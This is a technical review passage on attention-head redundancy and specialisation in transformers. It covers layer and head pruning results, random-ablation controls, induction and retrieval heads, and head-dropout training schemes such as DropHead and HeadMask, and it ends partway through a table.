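He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, removed half of the attention layers, and so half of the heads, from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 without retraining it. They left the feed-forward blocks in place. The model's performance dropped by 1.8%, and it ran 43% faster.

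To choose the layers, they compared the vector in the residual stream before an attention layer, $X$, with the vector after it, $Y$, which is $X$ plus the layer's output. The layer's importance is

$$S = 1 - \frac{X \cdot Y}{\lVert X \rVert \, \lVert Y \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If the layer barely changes the vector's direction, the cosine is close to one and the importance is close to zero. The scores were calculated once, on 256 sample texts, and the lowest-scoring layers were removed in one step.

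An earlier paper from the same group, *What Matters in Transformers?* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2024), reports scores for more levels of removal. The large Llama 3 model averaged 75.1 on four multiple-choice tests with all 80 of its attention layers, 75.2 with 32 removed, 73.3 with 40 removed and 71.0 with 48 removed. The 8-billion-parameter version, which has 32 attention layers, was less robust. Its average fell from 67.6 to 65.8 with 12 removed, 55.4 with 16 removed and 38.6 with 20 removed. On MMLU, a test of exam questions with four possible answers, removing 20 layers lowered its score from 65.5% to 23.0%, about what guessing would give.

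Removing feed-forward blocks lowered scores much more than removing attention layers. The full Llama 2 70B scored 73.9, compared with 73.8 without 32 of its attention layers and 55.7 without 32 of its feed-forward blocks. This fits the idea that transformers have more attention than they need. Similar methods work on image models. In *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026), moderate pruning sometimes made a model more accurate on average than the original.

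He and colleagues (2026) report that attention layers look redundant even in randomly initialised models. They suggest three causes: attention patterns that involve few tokens, vectors that have become too similar across positions, and attention outputs that are small compared with the residual stream. An untrained model has no abilities that removing a layer could damage, so redundancy here means that the layers change the vectors very little. The finding suggests that part of the redundancy comes from the architecture. But a small change can still carry important information, so the removal experiments are stronger evidence.

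### Which layers go, and on what test

The choice of layers matters a great deal in these experiments. He and colleagues compared their ranking of layers with random selection in Mistral-7B, a language model with 32 attention layers. The model averaged 67.0 on four multiple-choice tests, where guessing would give about 31. The scores for random selection are averages over five draws.

| Attention layers removed | Chosen by similarity | Chosen at random |
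|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0 | 61.5 |
| 8 | 66.9 | 49.6 |
| 12 | 64.8 | 39.4 |

Removing randomly chosen attention layers without retraining quickly does severe damage to the model. Some of this damage may come from random selections that include a vital layer, such as an early one. The layers removed first under the similarity score are mostly deep in the network.

Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, found an equally strong effect of depth. Disabling attention in the top eight of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, which hold a quarter of its heads, lowered the model's average on six multiple-choice tests from 65.6 to 60.4. Disabling it in the bottom eight lowered the average to 32.7, no better than guessing. Liu and Liu argue that the vectors at different positions become more alike in the higher layers, so a head's queries and keys produce nearly equal attention weights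 and the head just averages similar vectors.

The method removes the heads' queries and keys but keeps their value and output matrices, so each position processes only its own vector. It then multiplies the result by a factor between 0 and 1, chosen for each layer to keep the model's predictions of ordinary text as good as possible. In three of the eight layers the best factor was zero, which removes the attention layer's contribution.

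With this rescaling, the multiple-choice average recovered to 64.0. Losses were larger on tasks where the model has to write its answer. The average over five such tasks fell from 43.1 to 31.1, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, fell from 49.7% to 36.2%. Without the rescaling, GSM8K accuracy was 1.3%. Looking only at the multiple-choice results would therefore make a quarter of the heads seem almost useless.

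Removing attention layers also hurts performance on long inputs. He et al. tested a version of Llama 2 7B on sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories, using prompts of 2,000 to 14,000 tokens that contained example questions. Removing eight attention layers cut its average accuracy from 65.6% to 48.0%. Removing the same number from Mistral-7B had barely lowered its scores on standard tests.

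Results like these have led some researchers to stop treating redundancy as a property of the network alone. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models* compares seven search methods on three model families and finds that different objectives lead to qualitatively different choices of layers. There may therefore be no single ranking of layers that holds for every purpose.

### Removing random heads without retraining

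Removing heads scattered across the network is less disruptive than removing the same number by dropping whole layers, because every layer usually keeps some of its heads. In *ElastiFormer*, Liu, Sui and colleagues (2024) removed growing numbers of randomly chosen heads from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, without retraining it. They measured the change in loss and how often the model still predicted the same next token. The first few removals had a negligible effect. After that, performance deteriorated at different rates on maths problems and programming tasks.

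Liu and colleagues then trained small routing modules to choose which heads to use for each token. With these modules, the model matched its original performance using 38% of its attention parameters at a time. The other 62% can't necessarily be deleted, because different tokens can use different heads.

Other recent experiments have removed far smaller shares of heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing five random heads of the 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B changed the results on seven of eight tests by less than 3%. The score on the eighth, GSM8K, fell by about 6%, with a standard deviation nearly as large. Zeroing five heads selected for their role in maths cut the GSM8K score by about 41%. A random set of five has only about a 2% chance of including any of those heads, so a handful of random trials will probably miss them all.

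At an even finer scale, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, masked randomly chosen individual units in attention layers, 100 times for each setting. Masking 1,000 units raised perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, from 13.5 to 14.1 in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but from 17.9 to 28.2 in one with 1 billion. These results are weak evidence about whole heads, because masking scattered units rarely removes an entire head.

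Many researchers now use random removal mainly as a control, to show that the heads they selected matter more than others. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) compares removing heads in random order with removing them in an order based on what they appear to do, and *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) plots the results for random sets as a band behind its main curves. How the random set is chosen affects how harmless random removal looks. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same mask variables as Michel and colleagues, but draws its random set only after excluding the 20 top-ranked components. This makes the comparison clear, but probably understates the damage from a truly random draw.

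The term "random ablation" can also be misleading. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), it means replacing a head's output with that of another randomly chosen head. This gives the model wrong information, whereas a random mask only removes the head's output.

### Why a flat start does not prove that heads are idle

In many of these curves, performance barely changes at first, then falls steeply. Redundancy explains this well, because a model with spare heads would lose little performance until all the spares were masked. But the shape of the curve is very weak evidence of how many heads were doing useful work.

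Suppose two models have 1,000 heads each. The first relies on five functions, with six heads able to perform each one, and doesn't use its other 970 heads. The second relies on 100 functions, with ten heads able to perform each one, so it uses every head. One remaining head is enough to perform a function, and a model fails when a mask removes all the heads for at least one function. At a drop rate of $p$, the first model keeps working with probability $(1-p^6)^5$ and the second with probability $(1-p^{10})^{100}$.

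| Drop rate | 970 idle heads | No idle heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 30% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 92% | 91% |
| 70% | 53% | 6% |
| 90% | 2% | 0% |

The two curves are almost identical up to a drop rate of 50%. Every head in both models is redundant in Michel and colleagues' sense, but most of the heads are useless in the first model only.

Performance can also collapse suddenly when a few parts are harmless to remove separately but essential as a group. Qin and colleagues found an extreme case involving four units in the feed-forward blocks of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The model's normal perplexity was 17.9. Masking any one of the four units left perplexity below 18.5, and masking any three left it below 25, but masking all four raised it to about 1.6 million. Tested one at a time, each unit would have seemed redundant. Qin and colleagues found nothing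 as dramatic in attention layers, so the result shows that this pattern can occur in a transformer, but not that it occurs among heads.

The choice of measurement can also flatten the start of a curve. In a multiple-choice test, a model gets full credit for a question if it gives the right answer the highest probability. That probability could fall from 90% to 40% without changing the score, provided each of the other options stays below 40%. Removing more heads would then make many answers wrong at about the same time. This can't explain every flat start. Liu and colleagues measured the loss, which rises as the probability of the right answer falls, and it also barely changed when they removed only a few heads.

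## The case that a few specialised heads do most of the work

Voita and colleagues found that the heads that survive pruning often have recognisable functions. This suggests an alternative to the redundancy view, in which a small number of heads perform definite functions, such as attending to the previous word, and removing a few random heads is usually harmless because it usually misses them. To support this view, researchers have to show that particular heads perform recognisable functions and also, which is much harder, that removing those heads does more damage than removing others.

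### Three kinds of head in a translation model

Voita and colleagues trained models with 48 encoder heads each to translate English into Russian, German and French. To find out which heads contributed most to a prediction, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes the score of the highest-scoring next word and works backwards through the network, splitting the score among the components that produced it. If two inputs add 6 and 2 to a sum, the method assigns them three quarters and one quarter of the credit. In each layer, a few heads received far more credit than the rest. Voita and colleagues normalised the credit within each layer, so it can only be used to compare heads in the same layer.

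Many of the highest-ranked heads were positional. Their largest attention weight averaged more than 0.8, so they took most of their information from a single neighbouring word.

Other heads were syntactic, meaning that they linked grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject. Related words often stand close together, so a head could appear to track grammar just by attending to the previous word. Voita and colleagues therefore counted a head as syntactic only if it was at least 10% more accurate than always choosing the word at the best fixed distance. In a model trained on film and television subtitles, the best head found a verb's subject 77% of the time, compared with 45% for the best fixed distance. In a model trained on WMT data, a standard collection for translation research, the figures were 45% and 35%. For some relations there was hardly any difference. On the WMT data,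 the best head for finding a noun's adjective scored 74%, and the best fixed distance scored 72%.

The third kind was a single head in the first layer that attended to the rarest words in the sentence. In the subtitle model, it picked out the rarest token 66% of the time, excluding sentences made up entirely of very common tokens. Every model that Voita and colleagues examined had such a head, and it always received the most credit in its layer. Training therefore seems to produce such a head reliably, whatever the target language.

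### Gates that close under a penalty

The other heads might have been useless, or they might have done something equally important but harder to describe. To find out, Voita and colleagues pruned the model with their learned gates. With $g_i$ as the gate that multiplies the output of head $i$, the training loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i P(g_i \neq 0)$$

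A penalty based on the number of open gates changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training. Voita and colleagues therefore made the gates random. For each batch, every gate takes a value between zero and one, with some probability of being exactly zero, and training adjusts that probability separately for each head. The method resembles head dropout with a learned drop rate for each head. Roughly, a gate stays open only if its head lowers the translation loss by more than $\lambda$, the penalty for each open gate. By the end of training, nearly every gate was almost always open or almost always closed, so Voita and colleagues could fix each one at one or zero.

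Voita and colleagues first put gates on the encoder heads only. The English–Russian model trained on WMT data needed 10 of its 48 encoder heads to stay within 0.15 BLEU of its original score. The subtitle model lost only 0.25 BLEU with four encoder heads left. With 17 heads left, the subtitle model still had at least one for every function they had identified.

They then put gates on all 144 heads. The full English–Russian model scored 29.6 BLEU on the WMT data. The table shows the difference from that score for pruned models and for models trained from the start with the same few heads.

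| Heads left in total | Heads left in the encoder | Change in BLEU after pruning | Change in BLEU when trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 14 | +0.02 | −0.13 |
| 58 | 12 | −0.24 | −0.65 |
| 36 | 8 | −0.54 | −1.04 |
| 26 | 5 | −0.70 | −1.19 |

The model lost only 0.7 BLEU when pruned from 144 heads to 26. Pruning removed encoder heads first and kept the heads that connect the decoder to the encoder longest, especially in the higher layers. This fits Michel and colleagues' finding that cutting the last encoder-decoder attention layer to one head severely damaged the model. Models trained from scratch with few heads scored up to half a BLEU point lower than pruned ones. Voita and colleagues suggest that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model starts with only a few.

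The late closure of specialised heads is weaker evidence of their importance than the direct confirmation claimed in "Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention", because the encoder heads kept learning while the gates closed. As the number of heads fell, positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well, so a surviving head may have acquired its function during pruning. The experiment shows that a small model needs these functions, but not that the original model depended on the same heads for them.

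### Readable attention patterns can mislead

Labels such as "positional" describe where a head attends, but the model may make little use of the information it gets there. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied this problem in small transformers that learned to close nested brackets in the right order. Their models had two layers with one head each and got at least 97% of closing brackets right, but most did not use the obvious solution of attending to the last bracket still open. Models that differed only in their random starting weights had attention patterns nearly as different as random patterns (average difference 2.20, against 2.85 for random patterns). Wen and colleagues also proved that a transformer can solve the task while giving every earlier token equal attention.

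In the opposite case, a one-layer model trained to copy its input was more than 90% accurate, and its head seemed to attend only to closing brackets. This pattern is easy to describe but doesn't help copy the other tokens. The residual stream can carry each token to the output without attention.

These results show why a head's label needs support from an experiment that changes the head. Wen and colleagues used toy models with very few heads, though, so the labels in Voita and colleagues' models could still be correct.

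### What a fair comparison with random heads needs

The usual experiment compares removing heads chosen for their supposed function with removing the same number of random heads from the same model. If removing the chosen heads does much more damage, the number of heads removed cannot explain the difference. But the two sets may also differ in ways other than function.

One is depth. Liu and Liu found that losing attention in early layers can do far more damage than losing it in late ones, so heads chosen mostly from early layers would tend to matter more than random heads even if they didn't perform their supposed function. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), which examines models that process images and text, notes that a few layers can dominate when researchers rank all of a model's heads in one list. As an alternative, it selects a fixed number of heads from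 every layer and compares them with random sets that have the same number per layer.

For a fair comparison, the random heads should also have output vectors of similar average length to those of the chosen heads. Masking heads with much shorter output vectors would do less damage for that reason alone.

Researchers also need to compare the chosen heads with many random sets. If the chosen heads are no different from random ones, there is still a one in six chance that masking them will do more damage than masking any of five random sets. With 19 random sets, that chance falls to one in 20.

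Even a perfectly matched comparison shows only that the chosen heads are unusually important. They are specialised in a useful sense only if removing them mainly harms the behaviour that their supposed function would affect, rather than harming every task equally.

### Induction heads and retrieval heads

The best-known specialised heads in language models are induction heads. When the current token has appeared before, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and "Mrs" comes up again, the head raises the probability of "Dalloway".

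Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, linked induction heads to in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to improve predictions. They measured this ability as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, the gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. The timing could have been a coincidence, or both changes could have had a common cause.

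Olsson and colleagues tested how much in-context learning depends on induction heads by removing heads from small trained models. In models with only attention layers, almost all the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. For small models that also had feed-forward blocks, they considered the evidence only suggestive, because in-context learning might come from heads and feed-forward blocks working together. They did not remove heads from their large models. They also warned that if two heads do similar things, testing each one separately can hide the importance of both.

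Another of their experiments did not remove anything. An induction head normally needs help from a head in an earlier layer, which tells each position what the previous token was, so a model with one layer cannot form one. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key was a learned mixture of the current and previous tokens' keys:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

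where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between zero and one. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, which they had barely done before. This is good evidence that induction is enough to produce it, though larger models may have other ways of doing the same thing.

An induction head may also do more than copy repeated sequences. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found one that met the definition by copying repeated random tokens, but also matched words in a French or German sentence to their English equivalents.

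Random removal became a standard control in later work. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu et al., 2024) identified heads that copy relevant facts from a long text into the answer. Removing these retrieval heads made models miss the facts and invent answers, while removing other heads at random had little effect on retrieval. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) extends this approach to eight functions in Llama 3.1 8B, including retrieval, knowledge recall and arithmetic. It compares masking the top-ranked heads for a function with masking the same number of random heads, and describes the important heads as sparse and unevenly distributed across the layers. If the heads for a function cluster at certain depths, random heads drawn from the whole model are a poor comparison, because many will come from other depths.

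### Making a model perform a task by keeping certain heads

Removing heads shows whether a model needs them. In *Heads up! Large Language Models Can Perform Tasks Without Your Instruction*, Han, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a selected group of heads is enough to produce a behaviour, by masking the other heads and leaving the weights unchanged. With the right mask, language models performed specific tasks without instructions. The researchers call the groups of heads responsible "functional pathways", and found that suppressing heads outside a pathway could improve performance on its task.

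*AHAMask* (2025) applies the idea to language models that process sound. Each head has a score, and training changes nothing else in the model. During training, a function with adjustable sharpness turns the scores into values close to zero or one. The finished masks performed as well as written instructions or better, both on single tasks and on combinations of tasks.

These results don't show that a model uses the same heads when it follows an ordinary instruction. Training a mask for 1,024 heads adjusts 1,024 choices to produce the desired behaviour, so the choice of what to remove can itself supply a skill. Wen and colleagues proved an extreme version of this. A large enough transformer with random weights almost certainly contains a close approximation of any given smaller transformer, and removing the right individual weights exposes it. Masking whole heads is much less flexible, and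 a trained language model already has many skills, so the masks probably do largely select existing abilities. A good check would be to remove only the heads in the pathway and see whether the model can still follow an instruction to do the task.

*Causal Head Gating*, which learns gates for heads in Llama 3 models, found several small sets of heads that were each sufficient for the same task. A model may therefore need only a few heads for a task, but not one specific set. The paper also found that a head's role depended on which other heads were active.

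### Heads that respond to content and heads that respond to structure

A recent experiment shows that results can depend heavily on which random heads are chosen. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave people and language models short everyday puzzles, such as whether a painting to the north of someone is still to the north after they turn around. Both tended to make the same mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan wanted to know which heads caused this similarity.

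For each puzzle, they wrote three variants that changed the structure (a painting to the south instead of the north) and three that changed only irrelevant content (a mountain instead of a painting). They ran the model on the original puzzle, but replaced one head's activity with that head's activity on a variant, and measured how much the answer changed. They classed heads with large effects for content variants as content-sensitive, and those with large effects for structural variants as abstraction-sensitive. They used 2,730 pairs of puzzles.

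They then set the outputs of the top-ranked heads of each type to zero in Google's language model gemma-4-12b and measured how well its answers matched the pattern of human accuracy. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of heads drawn at random from the remaining ones, averaging over five draws. Removing even a few content-sensitive heads greatly weakened this match. The difference from removing random heads was nearly 15 times its standard error, and almost as clear across 15 models combined. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than removing random ones.

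Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that content-sensitive heads are responsible for the human-like answers. The size of the effect supports their conclusion, but depth may explain part of the effect. They found that content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers than abstraction-sensitive heads, while the random heads could come from any layer. Removing early heads generally does more damage, so depth alone could explain why removing content-sensitive heads did the most damage, random heads less and abstraction-sensitive heads the least. Testing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the targeted sets would separate the two explanations.

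The damage was also less clear for accuracy than for similarity to people. The difference in accuracy between masking content-sensitive heads and masking random ones was only about 2.5 times its standard error.

### A counterexample from biology

Heads picked out as specialised sometimes appear to matter less than random ones. Geneformer is a transformer trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells, and some biologists have treated its attention weights as a guide to which genes regulate which others. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability*, Kendiukhov (2026) ranked the model's 324 heads by how well their attention weights matched known regulatory relationships, then removed the highest-ranked heads.

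The model had to predict which genes change activity when experimenters suppress another gene. The score is the probability that an affected gene ranks above an unaffected one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The intact model scored 0.704.

| Heads removed | Top "regulatory" heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.704 | 0.701 |
| 20 | 0.703 | 0.697 |
| 50 | 0.701 | 0.704 |

Kendiukhov concludes that regulatory heads are less important than random ones and that the relevant computation is spread across the network, in contrast to the specialised heads that Voita and colleagues found in translation models. Removing 20 random heads did slightly more harm than removing 20 regulatory heads, and the difference is statistically clear. With 50 heads removed, the difference reverses, and neither score is significantly below that of the intact model. Removing 20 random heads therefore did more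 harm than removing 50, which suggests that the result depends heavily on which heads a random set contains.

The measurement may also be flawed. Removing all 18 heads in layer 14 left the score exactly unchanged, as did removing the feed-forward blocks in layers 13 to 15. That would be unlikely if those layers contributed to the score. A simpler explanation is that Kendiukhov calculated the score from the attention weights in layer 13, which score 0.704 by themselves. Nothing later in the network can affect those weights. The strongest matches with known regulatory relationships are in the late layers, so many of the "regulatory" heads may have come too late to affect the score.

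Another of Kendiukhov's measurements fits this explanation. Interfering with the regulatory heads changed the model's final output 23 times as much as interfering with the same number of random heads. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against specialisation, but better evidence that heads can match known biology without being needed for a particular prediction, and that random controls should come from the same layers as the heads under test.

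### Whether the other heads can adapt

Researchers have disagreed about specialisation since the earliest experiments. Kovaleva and colleagues (2019) switched off heads in BERT and found that the most important head in a layer usually did not have an interpretable attention pattern. Voita and colleagues found that most heads that survived pruning did have one. Wen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the two experiments define importance differently. Kovaleva and colleagues kept the other heads fixed, whereas Voita and colleagues let them adapt.

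The difference is easy to express in symbols. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the trained model, $S$ the set of heads removed, and $\mathcal{L}(\theta, S)$ the resulting loss. The damage with the other heads fixed, and the smallest damage possible after further training, are

$$D_{\text{fixed}}(S) = \mathcal{L}(\theta, S) - \mathcal{L}(\theta, \varnothing)$$

$$D_{\text{adapted}}(S) = \min_{\theta'} \mathcal{L}(\theta', S) - \mathcal{L}(\theta, \varnothing)$$

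Further training could leave the weights as they are, so $D_{\text{adapted}}$ can never be larger than $D_{\text{fixed}}$, but it can be much smaller. If a model loses its only head for tracking the previous word, the fixed damage includes everything that depended on that head. After further training, another head may take over this job while still doing its own. The damage may then almost disappear, even though tracking the previous word is as necessary as before.

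Wen and colleagues present this as a conjecture, and they see advantages in both definitions. Ordinary training does not prepare a model to work with one head missing, so it may make more sense to treat heads as a group and let the rest adjust. But if the remaining heads change too much, they no longer correspond to the original model's heads, and their functions reveal little about that model.

This distinction resolves much of the conflict with the redundancy results. When Voita and colleagues used learned gates to remove 60% of all heads, their English–Russian model lost 0.24 BLEU. Budhraja and colleagues removed 60% at random, retrained their models and lost at most 0.15 BLEU. The models and training differed, so the gap between these figures means little, but there is no sign that careful selection helped. Most likely, translation requires certain functions, and many different heads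 can learn to perform them.

Which heads are removed matters much more if the model is not retrained afterwards. Michel and colleagues found that most heads can still be removed one at a time, but the model cannot rebuild a lost function by changing its weights. Later layers may compensate to some extent within the same forward pass. A trained model can therefore depend on a few specialised heads even though training could have given their functions to others.

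*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) describes a simplified mathematical model in which redundancy and specialisation occur together. If the model has $H$ heads and $F$ hidden features to detect, about $H - F$ heads can be removed after training without a significant loss of performance, which leaves roughly one head for each feature. With 12 heads and five features, seven heads would be redundant and five necessary. If the seven spare heads were not copies of the others, only one of the 792 possible choices of seven heads to remove would leave all five features covered. Removing seven heads at random would therefore almost always damage the model, even though most of its heads are redundant.

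## The case that training makes heads unequal and random masking can even them out

Which heads a trained model depends on may be partly a matter of chance, since retraining experiments suggest that many different heads can learn the same functions. Sun and colleagues argue that these chance differences are harmful, because heads that fall behind early in training never learn to contribute much. They compare this to a footballer who favours the right foot. The right foot gets more practice and improves, so the player uses it even more, and the left foot becomes a weakness.

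If this is correct, many heads are redundant only because they got too little useful training, and the model is worse than it could be. Masking heads at random during training (head dropout) should then improve the model, because the weaker heads would get more useful training when the stronger ones were masked. Head dropout has improved several translation and speech recognition models, but it could have done so for other reasons.

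### How an early lead could grow

A layer adds up its heads' outputs, so the gradient of the loss with respect to that sum, $g$, is the same for every head. How much a head learns from this gradient depends on the head's own weights. With $r^h$ as the head's result vector at one position and $W_O^h$ as its output matrix, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r^h} = (W_O^h)^{\top} g, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_O^h} = g\,(r^h)^{\top}$$

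A large output matrix leads to large updates to the matrices that produce the result vector, and a large result vector leads to large updates to the output matrix. Growth in one therefore speeds up growth in the other. As the leading heads reduce the error, $g$ usually shrinks for the whole layer, so the heads that are behind get smaller updates.

Suppose two heads must together contribute 1, and each head's contribution is the product of two weights. The first head's weights both start at 0.2 and the second head's at 0.1, so they contribute 0.04 and 0.01. If training reduces the squared error in small steps, all four weights grow by the same percentage at each step until the total reaches 1 and learning stops. The heads then contribute 0.8 and 0.2, so the gap between them has grown from 0.03 to 0.6, although they differed only in their starting weights. If each contribution were the product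 of three weights with the same starting values, the first head would end up contributing 99.5% of the total.

This calculation depends heavily on the optimiser. Transformers usually train with Adam, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so weights with small gradients can still change quickly. If all the weights in the two-weight example grew by the same amount at each step, the heads would end up contributing 0.57 and 0.43.

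Adam does not always stop some heads from dominating, however. In *A Mixture of h-1 Heads is Better than h Heads*, Peng, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) trained a model to weight different groups of heads. When they set the learning rate too high, the weights showed a "rich get richer" pattern, in which the model always picks the same group. They found that training these weights with plain gradient descent, instead of an optimiser such as Adam, helped to prevent this.

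### Heads become unequal during training

Michel and colleagues tested when differences between heads appear. They trained a small German-to-English translation model with six layers of eight heads for each kind of attention. At successive epochs, they pruned a copy of the model, removing the heads with the lowest importance scores first.

In epochs 1 and 2, BLEU fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, which suggests that most heads were about equally important. From epoch 10 onwards, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85% to 90% of its BLEU score. These heads still contributed, since a model that scored 30 would lose 3 to 4.5 points without them, but the model clearly depended on them less than on the rest.

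This is good evidence that inequality develops during training, but much weaker evidence that an accidental early lead causes it. Heads start with random weights, so they are bound to be roughly equal before they have learned anything. If some heads then learned useful functions and the task did not need the others, the pruning curves would look the same. The curves also don't track individual heads, so they don't show whether the heads slightly ahead in epoch 2 are the ones that matter in epoch 40.

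### Why masking should make heads more equal

The formula for the variance of a masked layer's output gives a reason to expect random masking to even out the heads. Let $a_h$ be the contribution of head $h$ in one direction, $Y$ the total after masking and rescaling by the fixed factor, and $t$ the value that would be best for the model. If the loss is the squared error, its average over all masks is

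$$\mathbb{E}\big[(t-Y)^2\big] = \Big(t-\sum_h a_h\Big)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_h a_h^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss with every head present, and the second is a penalty that masking adds. For a given total contribution, the sum of squares in the penalty is smallest when all the heads contribute equally. In the two-head example, a drop rate of 0.2 gives a penalty of 0.17 if the heads contribute 0.8 and 0.2, but 0.125 if they contribute 0.5 each.

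The penalty also makes the intact model's output too small. The penalty falls as the heads' total contribution shrinks, so the average loss is lowest when each of the two heads contributes 0.44, and the output is 0.89 instead of 1. With 16 heads, the total would be 0.98, so the shortfall is small in a layer with many heads.

The same calculation applies to every direction in the residual stream. The total penalty is smallest when every head produces the same output vector, so masking favours heads that copy each other as well as heads that contribute equally. Real language models do not minimise squared error at each layer, and identical heads could not do many of the things a layer needs to do. The formula therefore describes a pressure on training that competes with the benefits of different heads.

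### DropHead and its V-shaped schedule

Zhou and colleagues designed DropHead to stop a few heads from dominating. They changed the drop rate over the course of training. With $p_0$ as the highest rate, $T$ as the total number of steps and $T_w$ as the length of the warm-up, an early period in which training gradually increases the learning rate, the drop rate at step $s$ is

$$p(s) = \begin{cases} p_0\left(1 - \dfrac{s}{T_w}\right) & \text{if } s \le T_w \\[2ex] p_0\,\dfrac{s - T_w}{T - T_w} & \text{if } s > T_w \end{cases}$$

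The masking rate starts high to keep a few heads from dominating early, falls to zero by the end of the warm-up so that the model can fit the data, and then rises again to reduce overfitting. Zhou and colleagues based the early peak on Michel and colleagues' finding that important heads emerge early. But Michel and colleagues also found that the heads were about equally important in the first two epochs, so a peak at the start may come too soon.

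They trained the big version of the 2017 transformer to translate from English to German, with $p_0$ set to 0.2, and compared several schedules:

| Drop rate for heads | BLEU |
|---|---|
| No head dropout | 28.7 |
| Constant | 29.2 |
| Rises from zero throughout training | 29.0 |
| Falls to zero throughout training | 28.7 |
| V-shaped | 29.4 |

If an early lead were the main problem, masking heads mostly in the early part of training should provide much of the benefit. The falling schedule does this but did not improve the score. The rising schedule starts with no masking and still raised the score by 0.3 points, which fits the idea that masking mainly reduces overfitting later in training.

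However, the V-shaped schedule scored 0.4 points higher than the rising one, and the two differ mainly during the warm-up. Early masking may therefore help only if later masking keeps the heads from becoming unequal again. The differences are also small, so chance could explain some of them.

Another result supports the early-lead account more clearly. Zhou and colleagues increased the number of heads in each layer from 16 to 32, making each head smaller so that the model had no more parameters. Without DropHead, this lowered the score from 28.7 to 28.4. With DropHead on the V-shaped schedule, the 32-head model scored 29.6, slightly better than the 16-head model, so random masking seems to have made the extra heads useful.

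Some of the gain over the baseline may come from a change in ordinary dropout. When Zhou and colleagues added DropHead, they also reduced ordinary dropout in the feed-forward layers from 0.3 to 0.2, because this worked best on their development data. They do not report a model with the lower rate and no DropHead. This would not affect the comparison between schedules if all the DropHead models used the same rate.

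The benefit was smaller for a model that had already been trained. On seven text classification tasks, scheduled DropHead raised the accuracy of a small transformer trained from scratch by an average of 0.8 percentage points. When Zhou and colleagues used it only to fine-tune BERT, the average gain was 0.4 points. They suspect that BERT's dominant heads had already formed during pretraining, which fits the early-lead account. But they point out that BERT was already close to the best known results, which left less room for improvement.

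### Removing the dominant head

To check whether DropHead reduced domination, Zhou and colleagues removed each head in turn from their translation models. They defined a layer's dominant head as the one whose removal did the most damage. The table shows the average change in BLEU from removing a layer's dominant head.

| Attention | No head dropout | Constant rate | V-shaped schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
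| Encoder | −0.47 | −0.31 | −0.28 |
| Encoder to decoder | −1.05 | −0.79 | −0.70 |
| Decoder | −0.32 | −0.27 | −0.25 |

With the V-shaped schedule, the damage was 22% to 40% smaller. The models still depended more on some heads than on others, but the difference was smaller than before. They also kept more of their performance when Zhou and colleagues pruned many heads at once.

This shows that the models trained with missing heads performed better when heads were missing, as one would expect, but it does not show why. The weaker heads might have learned new functions that the model could use when other heads were missing, or they might have learned copies of what the dominant head did. Later parts of a model can also make up for a lost head, and this happens even in models trained without dropout.

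### HeadMask: the most equal heads do not translate best

Sun and colleagues tested more directly whether inequality is harmful by comparing two kinds of masking that even out the heads to different degrees. They first confirmed that the heads of an ordinary translation model were unequal by ranking all 144 by importance, dividing them into eight groups of 18 and masking one group at a time. Masking the most important group greatly reduced translation quality, while nearly half of the heads made almost no difference.

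They then trained new models with HeadMask in two ways. Both versions mask 18 heads for each batch of training examples:

1. In random masking, the program picks any 18 heads, runs the batch without them and updates the weights.
2. In importance masking, the program first runs the batch with every head and calculates the importance scores, without changing any weights. It then masks the 18 most important heads, runs the batch again and updates the weights using the second run.

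Importance masking directly targets the supposed cause of the inequality by training the weaker heads whenever others start to dominate. But it needs about twice as much computation, because each batch goes through the model twice.

Both methods made the importance scores more equal. For Chinese-to-English translation, the variance of the scores was 77 without masking, 33 with random masking and 9 with importance masking. But the variance also falls when all the scores shrink together, and the average score fell from 27 to about 19 with either method. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean corrects for this. The table shows the resulting ratio for translation into English, along with the change in BLEU compared with no masking. The BLEU figures for Chinese are averages over three test sets.

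| Source language | Spread, no masking | Spread, random | Spread, importance | BLEU, random | BLEU, importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 32% | 29% | 16% | +0.69 | +0.37 |
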